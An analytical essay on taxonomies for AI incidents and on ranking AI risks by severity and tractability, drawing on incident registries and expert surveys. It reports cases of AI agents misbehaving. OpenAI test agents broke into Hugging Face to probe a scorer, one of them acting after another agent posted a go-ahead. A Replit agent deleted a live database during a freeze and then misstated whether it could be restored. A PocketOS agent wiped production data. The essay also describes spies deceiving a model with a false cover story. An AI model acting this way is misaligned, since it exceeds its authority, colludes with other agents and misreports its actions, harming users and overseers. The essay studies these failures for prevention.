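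OpenAI concedes that one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The state also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the losses that came before the attack support the claim that it was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it isn't a denial that the danger was known.

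The accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) first described them as trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. It didn't, so according to OpenAI the attack did not improve their scores.

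METR's conclusion is probably better supported, because it rests on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. But the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In any case, recording a single aim for "the AI system" would hide the agents that refused to take part, some because they considered the attack unethical.

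### Where the published schemes put them

| Taxonomy | Hugging Face | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy, entity | AI | Human, or AI because it did most of the work |
| MIT causal taxonomy, intent | Intentional | Intentional |
| MIT domain taxonomy | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Scott and Yampolskiy, agency | Negligent, if OpenAI should have foreseen it | Malicious |
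| Google DeepMind's areas | Misalignment | Misuse |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions | Malicious use |

The MIT intent code is the same for the Hugging Face and spying cases because it doesn't depend on whose goal led to the expected outcome. The agents expected to break into Hugging Face, and the spies expected to break into their targets. The agency scale measures only human intent, so it separates the two cases sharply. A reader who saw "intentional" next to the Hugging Face case could easily conclude that somebody at OpenAI had ordered the attack.

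The two counting errors also recur here. Someone counting how often AI agents break into computers might use the MIT subdomain for cyberattacks. That subdomain would include the espionage case but probably miss the Hugging Face case, because its definition covers people "using AI systems" as weapons. Within the domain for AI system safety, the Hugging Face case fits three subdomains: AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, and risks from several agents interacting. A coder who has to choose one will leave the case out of the other two counts.

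### Which defences the two cases share

Sorting by outcome puts both cases under "computer break-in", which is enough for the targets. KQED reports that Hugging Face's security team detected the intruders and shut them out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. The team didn't need to know whether the motive was spying or a better test score. Developers do need to know the motive, because only some of their defences would work in both cases.

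| Defence | Hugging Face | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Better security at the target | Helps | Helps |
| Monitoring agents and stopping them quickly | Helps | Helps |
| Training agents to doubt claims of permission | Helps | Helps |
| Isolating test systems from the internet | Helps | No effect, because the attackers used a product already on the market |
| Training agents to stop when a task is impossible | Helps | Little effect |
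| Banning accounts and vetting users | No effect, because the developer was the user | Helps, although attackers can open new accounts |

False permission played a part in both cases. The spies told Anthropic's model that it worked for a legitimate security firm. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated over an action it thought was unauthorised, then took it after another agent posted a go-ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and the same training might also make a model harder for spies to mislead. Anyone who treats "misuse" and "misalignment" as separate problems could easily overlook this shared remedy.

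Monitoring had a different role in each case. Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity itself, then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors with what it learned from the attack. METR's inquiry did not cover the planned fixes.

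OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products, because the test was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Using these safeguards throughout the test would have defeated part of its purpose, but monitoring and stronger isolation would not have. That is a reason to code the Hugging Face case as preventable with some difficulty. The espionage was harder for Anthropic to prevent, because a banned attacker can return with a new account and a better cover story.

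### The school in Minab

An airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 did clear harm, but its cause is unclear. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime. That death toll puts it at level 4. Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, had recommended the site as a target. Retired US general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision.

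CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage, reports that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI for the strike on an Iranian primary school. Some military staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding flaws in it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Pentagon began an investigation in March and had still not published it in late October.

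An editor can file this case by severity immediately, but would have to guess whether it was misuse or malfunction. If Palantir is right, Maven may have worked as designed on bad data, and the failure would lie partly in what staff expected of it. Even then, the editor has to decide whether the strike belongs in a list of AI failures, as with the alleged ricin plot.

### The case for mixed categories

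Mixed categories have practical advantages. A minister can understand "misuse" at once, but would need longer to understand "data theft, attackers aimed at harm, developer foresaw the general risk". It is also easier to organise a team around a few familiar names.

Mixed categories can also point to someone who can help. "Misuse" leads a developer to look at who has access to its models, and "misalignment" leads it to look at training and containment. This would have worked fairly well for the two break-ins, since account bans helped in the espionage case and better isolation would have helped at OpenAI.

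But the actor a category names isn't always the one most responsible. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for addressing most risks, including malicious use. The label "misalignment" can likewise draw attention to the model and away from the company that left its monitors off. The California Attorney General similarly dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decisions.

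Giving a case several labels removes some of the errors. If the Hugging Face attack is labelled both "cyberattack" and "misalignment", a search for either will find it. Analysts can also count all the cases of an outcome that the taxonomy splits by intent. If a database has 40 cases labelled as deliberate falsehoods and 35 as accidental ones, and five carry both labels, it has 70 cases of falsehood. But someone who sees only the total for each label will get 75, so the editors also need to publish how many cases carry both.

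This repair doesn't work for expert ratings of whole categories, because there are no individual cases to match. Nobody can work out afterwards how much of the danger experts saw in "dangerous capabilities" they also counted under weapons and cyberattacks. The survey would need a question about the overlap, or categories that don't overlap.

Adding more labels also doesn't show whose intent each one describes. The Hugging Face case could correctly be labelled both "intentional" and "negligent", but a reader would need to know that the first refers to the agents and the second to OpenAI. Soon after the attack became public, METR urged companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The findings would be much more useful in a field for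 the AI system's aim than under a general "intent" heading.

Extra labels also cannot replace missing facts. A cautious coder might label the Minab strike "misuse", "malfunction" and "over-reliance" to cover every possibility, but readers would see three findings about a case in which investigators have published none. "Unknown" is the accurate entry for its cause until investigators publish their findings.

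## Does sorting by causal mechanism help prevent failures?

Sorting failures by causal mechanism, the chain of technical and organisational steps that produced them, probably helps engineers choose defences and find gaps in their tests, but nobody seems to have shown that it leads to fewer failures. Public reports often omit the mechanism, annotators tend to record only its technical part, and categories that name a technology go out of date.

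### Same cause, same remedy

A defence has to act on some step that leads to the harm, so failures with the same mechanism should share a remedy even if they look nothing alike. Suppose a bank's loan model fills in missing incomes with the average, as the triage model does with missing blood tests. A death from sepsis is far more severe than a refused loan, but programming the software to withhold a score when an important value is missing would help with both.

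The MIT causal taxonomy is too coarse for preventing failures, since it records who or what caused a harm but not how. Engineers need categories closer to "the software guessed a missing value".

Some defences work even when no one knows the mechanism behind a failure. A nurse who reassesses every low-scoring patient would catch errors caused by missing blood tests, faulty sensors and mistyped ages. Sorting by mechanism is most useful when such a general check is too expensive or has already failed.

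### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe the three linked lists in the GMF taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database hosts:

- **Goals:** what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition.
- **Methods:** how its developers built it, for example with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots.
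- **Failures:** the technical reasons it went wrong, such as "concept drift", when the world changes after a model's training.

The lists are in this order because news reports nearly always reveal a system's goal, often its method, and seldom the cause of the failure. An annotator therefore works from the easiest question to the hardest:

1. Read the reports and record the system's goal.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods those systems used.
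3. Combine those cases with expert knowledge to identify the likely method.
4. Look up earlier incidents that involved the same method.
5. Infer the likely technical causes from all of this.

The annotator marks each label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable, and attaches the passage that supports it. In the triage case, an annotator could identify the goal immediately from a news story. If the story didn't mention the gap-filling rule, the annotator might still record incomplete data as a potential cause because similar models had failed that way.

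By 2022, expert annotators had applied the taxonomy to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They recorded an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes per incident, and marked 51% of all labels as only potential. The share of potential labels was probably higher for causes, because goals are easy to identify. If every goal was known, about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were only potential.

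Nearly four causes per incident is a good reason not to file each failure under just one. But the lookup steps could spread mistakes. If annotators guess that the first few face-recognition failures came from a limited dataset, later annotators will find those guesses when they look for precedents. The "potential" label reduces this risk only if people pay attention to it.

Coverage has grown slowly since the trial. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 188 of more than 750 incidents, about a quarter, had these labels in September 2024. The database had 1,505 incidents by June 2026, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), so annotators would have had to label roughly another 188 to keep the share at a quarter.

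The taxonomy is only for technical failures, so it isn't meant to cover everything in the database. Paeth and colleagues note that the database also includes harms in which nothing malfunctioned, such as deepfakes.

### The Agent Incident Registry

AI agents can do damage through the tools and permissions people give them, and general incident databases don't consistently record those tools and permissions. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates.

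Every record needs a working source link and an exact supporting quotation. Kumar and colleagues set aside 52 leads that didn't meet this standard. They also code who or what acted, how the event became public, how it began, and whether anyone suffered real harm. They mark any of these details missing from the source as "unknown".

The mechanisms come from a list of ten by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The table shows five of them. The defences in the last column are illustrations and not part of the registry.

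| Mechanism | Evidence needed for the code | A defence that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | Stop the agent from treating documents as instructions |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges | Give it fewer privileges |
| Supply chain | A plugin, model or software package is hostile or compromised | Check components before installing them |
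| Misplaced trust | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it | Have someone check the output independently |
| Rogue agent | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope | Monitor the agent and stop it quickly |

Of the 487 records, 451 have at least one code and 350 have more than one. The 36 without a code are outside the scheme, mostly because they involve errors of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. The registry also excludes deepfakes and most models that rank people, so neither the voice-cloning fraud nor the triage death would qualify.

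The most useful finding is a gap in how developers test agents. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a well-known test suite, an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published things unprompted, and 87 of these did real harm. A developer who tested only with InjecAgent would miss this kind of failure.

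The registry's percentages are much less informative. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. Excluding one prolific research website raises this to 31%, because the site publishes demonstrations and none of its records in this group involved real harm.

Comparisons between kinds of agent have the same problem. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8% of those for assistants. This gap isn't strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the records for assistants are researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry for how events became public, the figures were 45% and 42%. They warn that some groups are too small for firm conclusions, and they don't use the registry to estimate failure rates or how well controls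 work.

The second reviewer could see the first coder's labels, so the review didn't measure whether two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which is another reason for caution.

### Where the search for a cause stops

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson objected to the idea of a root cause. An investigator traces a loss back through the events that led to it. No event is naturally the first, so the "root cause" is whichever event the investigator decides to stop at. Investigators who want to assign blame often stop when they find someone they can hold responsible.

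Leveson's example is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. She lists seven explanations for the slip, including a pilot who didn't check the new course, a chart that used a different code from the computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explanation fully explains what happened and suggests a different remedy.

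A case from the registry can be interpreted in as many ways. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

| Where the inquiry stops | Remedy it suggests |
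|---|---|
| The agent ignored an instruction | Train the model to follow instructions more reliably |
| An agent doing development work could change live data | Separate the development database from the live one |
| The freeze didn't block the agent's commands | Add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act |
| The agent was wrong about recovery | Make backups easy to restore without the agent's help |
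| Replit offered the product without these controls | Require a safety review before release |

The machine-generated labels in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* cover only the first row. They list the main cause as "AI" and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness. Replit's repairs concerned the next three rows. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating the databases to "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack.

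If the separation works, that claim is reasonable for this mechanism, because an agent that can't reach live data can't delete it, however badly it follows instructions. The agent had said it "panicked" when some queries returned nothing. Replit didn't need to find out whether that was true, and the agent's mistake about recovery is a good reason not to rely on its explanation.

Even with the OWASP codes, how to classify the deletion depends on what the agent's "privileges" were. If they were whatever the software let it do, the deletion was tool misuse, but if they were what Lemkin had allowed, it was the work of a rogue agent. The first reading leads to tighter permissions and the second to closer monitoring, and Replit could sensibly have done both.

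Technical taxonomies usually leave out the category in the last row of the table. Leveson describes how the owners of a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, cut maintenance, staff and refrigeration in the years before the 1984 disaster. A worker's mistake while washing pipes triggered the leak, but she argues that something else would have triggered it otherwise. A similar leak had occurred at the plant a year earlier. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on her methods, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warn that organisations that fix only the symptoms end up "having the same accident over and over".

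Her alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators set limits for companies, managers for their staff, and operators for machines, while information flows back up. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or unenforced, or when the information is wrong or late. An investigator of the Replit incident would ask who should have blocked agents from live data, and why nobody did.

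The objection is strong against any scheme that gives each failure one cause, but weaker against the two schemes here, which allow several causes, though nearly all are technical. Pittaras and McGregor accept that safe design also depends on organisational processes, and planned to add other perspectives. The registry records safeguards and repairs, but Kumar and colleagues don't describe a field for the management decisions behind them.

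An inquiry like Leveson's also needs far more information than most incident databases have. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes CAST, the investigation method based on STAMP, for serious incidents with advanced AI. Investigators have used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max crashes and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. However, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP will be as useful for AI, and warns that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof that a system is safe. I would use CAST for the few worst failures and, for the rest, record several causes, including organisational ones.

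### What public reports leave out

An annotator can classify an incident by its mechanism only if somebody has described that mechanism. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that databases built from news articles lack the agent's activity logs, details of the system, and information about the tools it used. An investigator would need these to tell a misunderstood instruction from a hidden malicious one.

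The registry has the same gaps despite its stricter rules. For 390 of its 487 records (80%), the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. No record shows how much access the agent had to its tools. An engineer choosing defences would probably want those two facts most.

Official investigations can fill such gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how a researcher used detailed reports published by transport regulators to draw broad lessons from the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no such reports.

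Requiring companies to report their failures could help, depending on what information the forms require. Sidhu and colleagues compare two approaches. Under the European Commission's draft template, companies first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the root cause in a final report. Under the OECD's framework, people filing reports choose from categories such as overreliance and human error at the start, and say whether the AI system was the direct cause or only contributed. The European approach seems safer for complicated failures because early guesses can be hard to correct, but it depends on someone completing the investigation.

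Even the developer may not know the answer. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed.

### Categories that age

Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". Editors could keep adding categories, but then counts from different years would no longer be comparable.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, which lists the taxonomy's most common labels, already looks dated. The most common known technologies are visual object detection (74 incidents), image segmentation (50) and convolutional neural networks (47), all typical of systems that recognise images. But in about half of recently reported incidents, the systems' purpose is to generate video, voices or images. The page lists code generation as a potential goal in only one incident.

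This is partly due to which incidents annotators have labeled so far, not to the categories themselves. Pittaras and McGregor let annotators create new labels, and "transformer" is already listed as a potential technology in 33 incidents. But the list will be a poor guide to current failures until someone labels the newer incidents.

A new scheme can also leave many cases unsorted. Kumar and colleagues sorted the 487 events into eight groups by how each began, and 113 (23%) ended up in "other". If those 113 share a few common mechanisms, the registry's users won't see those mechanisms in the totals.

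Categories that describe what people and agents do may last longer than ones that name a technology. For example, "A program under development could change live data" would have made sense to an engineer in 1990 and will probably still make sense when transformers are no longer used. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts failures in how people and agents work together, and its categories fit all 23 further cases they were tried on. This suggests the list is fairly complete for now, though only failures of later systems can show how well it lasts.

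### Have repeat failures become rarer?

Nine months after the Replit case, another company's coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment. According to the founder's account, reported by ITPro, it encountered a mismatched credential, tried to fix the problem, and used an access token to delete live data.

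In both failures, an agent doing development work could reach live data, and the remedy Replit had announced would probably have helped PocketOS too. Grouping the failures by mechanism was therefore useful, but Replit's repair didn't protect another company's customers. There is no sign that anyone at PocketOS had consulted an incident database, so the case doesn't show that sorting by mechanism fails when people use it.

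Someone looking for precedents would need the incidents to be well grouped. On the AI Incident Database's page for the Replit case, a human editor recommends an incident in which a Google coding tool deleted a user's files. Automatic text matching instead brings up a security robot that fell into a fountain and software that labelled Black people as gorillas.

I know of no study showing that classifying AI failures by causal mechanism reduced repeat failures. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) has the largest relevant collection, with 9,705 incident entries, and classifies the reported responses, from technical fixes to lawsuits and denials. Popchanovska and colleagues didn't check whether organisations carried out these responses or whether the same failures happened again.

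Trends in the databases can't settle the question either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but that could happen even if no such failures were prevented. If they made up 50 of 100 incidents one year and 60 of 300 a few years later, their share would fall from 50% to 20% while their number rose.

A proper test would count how often people use agents as well as how often agents fail. Suppose 10,000 companies use coding agents and 20 lose a live database in a year. Two years later, 30,000 companies use them and 40 lose one. The number of losses has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 20 to about 13 per 10,000 companies. To attribute the improvement to sorting by mechanism, researchers would also have to compare companies that used the categories to choose their defences with similar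 companies that didn't.

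## Does the order change when tractability is counted?

Counting tractability changes the order for some risks, though the evidence is thin. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, competition between AI developers moves from the middle of the list to first place if we sort the risks by the proportion of each that mitigation would remove. Environmental harm starts level with competition and drops to last. However, the survey had no question about tractability. Two other groups of experts rated tractability, or something close to it, but for research areas and security measures instead of risks.

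### Tractable for whom, by when and at what cost?

How tractable a risk is depends on who is trying to prevent it, their budget and how long they have. In the fraud case, a bank could introduce a hold on payments to new recipients within a few months and prevent about a third of its customers' losses. The maker of the voice-cloning software could demand proof of the speaker's consent, but thieves might switch to another product. A government could make every bank adopt the hold, which would protect more people but could take years. The pensioner could ring the grandson back, which costs nothing but protects only one person. A single tractability score for "voice-cloning fraud" would leave out these differences.

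Results also aren't proportional to spending. A few weeks of work would remove the gap-filling error from the triage software, and spending more on that error would then add nothing. One firm's tests do little to prevent the blackout until its rivals take part, so the first million euros might achieve almost nothing and the tenth a great deal. A foundation that makes one-year grants could reasonably call the blackout risk hopeless, while an electricity regulator with a ten-year plan might find reducing it a good use of money.

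Some official advice leaves out tractability. According to Saeri and colleagues, the risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Suppose one risk causes ten deaths a year and another causes five, and a government has €3 million to spend. Under this rule, €2 million goes to the first risk and €1 million to the second. If each million prevents 0.1 deaths a year from the first risk but one death a year from the second, the government saves 1.2 lives a year, whereas spending everything on the second risk would save three.

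### How the Delphi study worked

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds they see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. Researchers use the method to clear up misunderstandings and to stop high-status members from swaying the rest.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November; 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

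For each of the 24 risks in the MIT domain taxonomy, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, according to how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. An expert who gave 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points to levels 1 to 5 would have a mean severity of:

(0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.15

The same expert would be giving a 15% chance to a catastrophe, level 5 on the scale described earlier (for example, more than a million deaths).

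Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues gave no budget because they thought a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers without meaning much to the experts. They accept that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

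These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

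Only 0.05 points of mean severity separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals overlap heavily. The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts, but don't measure how accurate the experts are.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which may well be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

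### Ranking the risks in four ways

Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks. The chance of catastrophe fell much more for some risks than for others, but it remained at least 5% for all of them.

If a risk starts with a chance of catastrophe *s* and mitigation lowers it to *r*, there are at least four ways to rank it:

- **Initial chance:** *s*, the danger if nobody does anything new.
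- **Absolute fall:** *s* − *r*, the percentage points that mitigation removes.
- **Proportional fall:** (*s* − *r*) ÷ *s*, the share of the initial chance that mitigation removes.
- **Residual risk:** *r*, the danger that remains.

The next table applies all four to the five risks above, plus environmental harm and AI misalignment. Numbers in brackets are ranks among these seven, where 1 is the highest value.

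| Risk | Initial chance | Absolute fall | Proportional fall | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (1) | 10 points (1=) | 44% (4) | 12% (1=) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% (2) | 9 points (3) | 43% (5) | 12% (1=) |
| Power centralisation | 18% (3) | 7 points (5) | 39% (6) | 11% (4) |
| Environmental harm | 17% (4=) | 5 points (7) | 29% (7) | 12% (1=) |
| AI misalignment | 17% (4=) | 8 points (4) | 47% (2) | 9% (5) |
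| Competitive dynamics | 17% (4=) | 10 points (1=) | 58% (1) | 7% (6=) |
| False information | 13% (7) | 6 points (6) | 45% (3) | 7% (6=) |

Most of these figures come from Saeri and colleagues. The initial chance for environmental harm and the residual risk for false information come from a trade-press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. These two figures deserve slightly less trust because the article wrongly lists fraud and scams, rather than weapons and cyberattacks, as the top concern of the experts in the study.

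Competition and environmental harm change rank the most. They rank equally before mitigation, which removes more than half of the danger from competition but less than a third of that from environmental harm. Competition therefore ranks joint last by residual risk, and environmental harm joint first. A funder looking for risks that respond to mitigation and a regulator concerned with the remaining danger could use the same survey and start from opposite ends of the ranking.

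Dangerous capabilities come first or joint first on every measure except proportional fall. Weapons and cyberattacks follow closely, which is expected because the two categories overlap so much. False information has the lowest initial chance, but its chance falls by about the same proportion as those of the two leading risks.

The residual figures are whole percentages, so rounding alone could change the order of second to sixth place in the ranking by proportional fall, but not first or last place. Inequality and unemployment, a category not in the table, ended at 11%, the same as power centralisation.

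The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* can also rank the 24 risks in a fifth order, by how much mitigation reduces their mean severity. Mean severity includes the less extreme harms that the chance of catastrophe leaves out. But the largest and smallest reductions differ by only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, so small changes in the ratings could reorder much of the list.

### Which measure is closest to tractability?

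A funder who wants to prevent catastrophes needs to know the absolute fall in risk and what it would cost. Suppose removing ten points from competition cost $20 billion and removing six from false information cost $2 billion. Each billion would remove half a point from competition and three points from false information, so false information would come first. The survey includes no costs, so nobody can do this calculation with real figures.

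The proportional fall is a better guide to how responsive a risk is to mitigation, but it can make a trivial gain look impressive. Halving a risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, for example, removes only 0.1 percentage points.

Residual risk is the easiest of the four to misread. The risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks had two of the three largest absolute falls in the table, but they remained near the top because they had started there. PPC Land says of the five risks that stayed above 10% that "no amount of reasonable effort fully fixes" them, which is true of every risk in the survey, since none fell to zero. The 10% line has no special meaning, and Saeri and colleagues say small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

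MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes experts on the same five risks and describes the quotations as views on "tractability". One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it. That is a good reason to expect resistance to reform, but the panel as a whole thought mitigation would remove 39% of the danger from power centralisation and only 29% of that from environmental harm.

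### What the falls can't show

Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the falls as tractability scores. The largest falls are mostly in risks with a high initial chance of catastrophe. They suggest that experts may think these risks respond better to mitigation, that mitigation may already be under way, or that these risks may have further to fall. The study's design can't separate these explanations. They also didn't ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk was, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions.

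When mitigation reduces every risk by the same proportion, risks that start higher fall by more percentage points. If every risk is halved, one that starts at 20% falls by ten points and one that starts at 10% falls by five. Measuring each fall as a proportion of the starting risk removes this distortion, but the falls for the seven risks still range from 29% to 58%. Competition fell about twice as far as environmental harm, although both started at about 17%, so their starting points can't explain the difference.

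The scenario's wording may explain this, because it assumes that organisations and governments make an effort to address AI risks. Competition is one of the main reasons they might not, since a developer that slows down to work on safety bears the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit. An expert told to assume a sensible response may therefore have assumed that much of the competition was gone. If so, the 58% fall shows how much a joint effort would help, but is little guide to how hard it would be to start one.

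The figures may, however, understate the value of reducing competition. *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, by Burnham, quotes Slattery, one of the study's leaders, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If less competition also meant better security and more careful testing, some of the benefits would appear in other rows of the table. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards on the models themselves, such as filters on what users can ask, which could reduce many risks at once. Ranking risks one by one counts only part of the benefit of such a safeguard.

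The survey also doesn't show who could bring about the falls. The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk. Governments and regulators usually scored as high as AI developers, while members of the public scored lower. But each rating combined a group's skills and resources with its obligation to act and its causal influence, so a group could score high because it ought to act, even if it could achieve very little.

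Another doubt is how much of the danger is due to AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI might have become associated with risks it hadn't increased.

AI-specific mitigations can remove only the part of a risk that comes from AI, so including the rest can make the risk look less tractable. Suppose 8 of the 21 points for weapons and cyberattacks would be there without AI. Mitigation would then have cut the AI part from 13 points to 4, a fall of 69%, compared with 43% for the total.

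Pessimism among the experts matters less for the order. If every chance of catastrophe were a tenth of the panel's estimate, the absolute reductions would also be a tenth as large, but all four rankings would stay the same. The rankings would change only if the experts exaggerated some risks more than others, which is quite possible because a different group rated each risk and some risks have no track record to check against.

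### Asking about tractability directly

A survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did include a question about tractability, with a budget and a deadline. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical research areas in AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so. They said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

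- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over the next two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

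| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
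| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Tractability has little influence on the order within this group, because all five scores are between 4.22 and 4.33. It matters more for eight areas that scored high on importance but too low on tractability to join the group. Some involve security engineering, such as controlling access to models, securing the supply chain, and "confidential computing", which protects data while a computer is processing it. The rest involve understanding models more deeply, for example by examining their internal reasoning or extracting the knowledge stored in them. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes.

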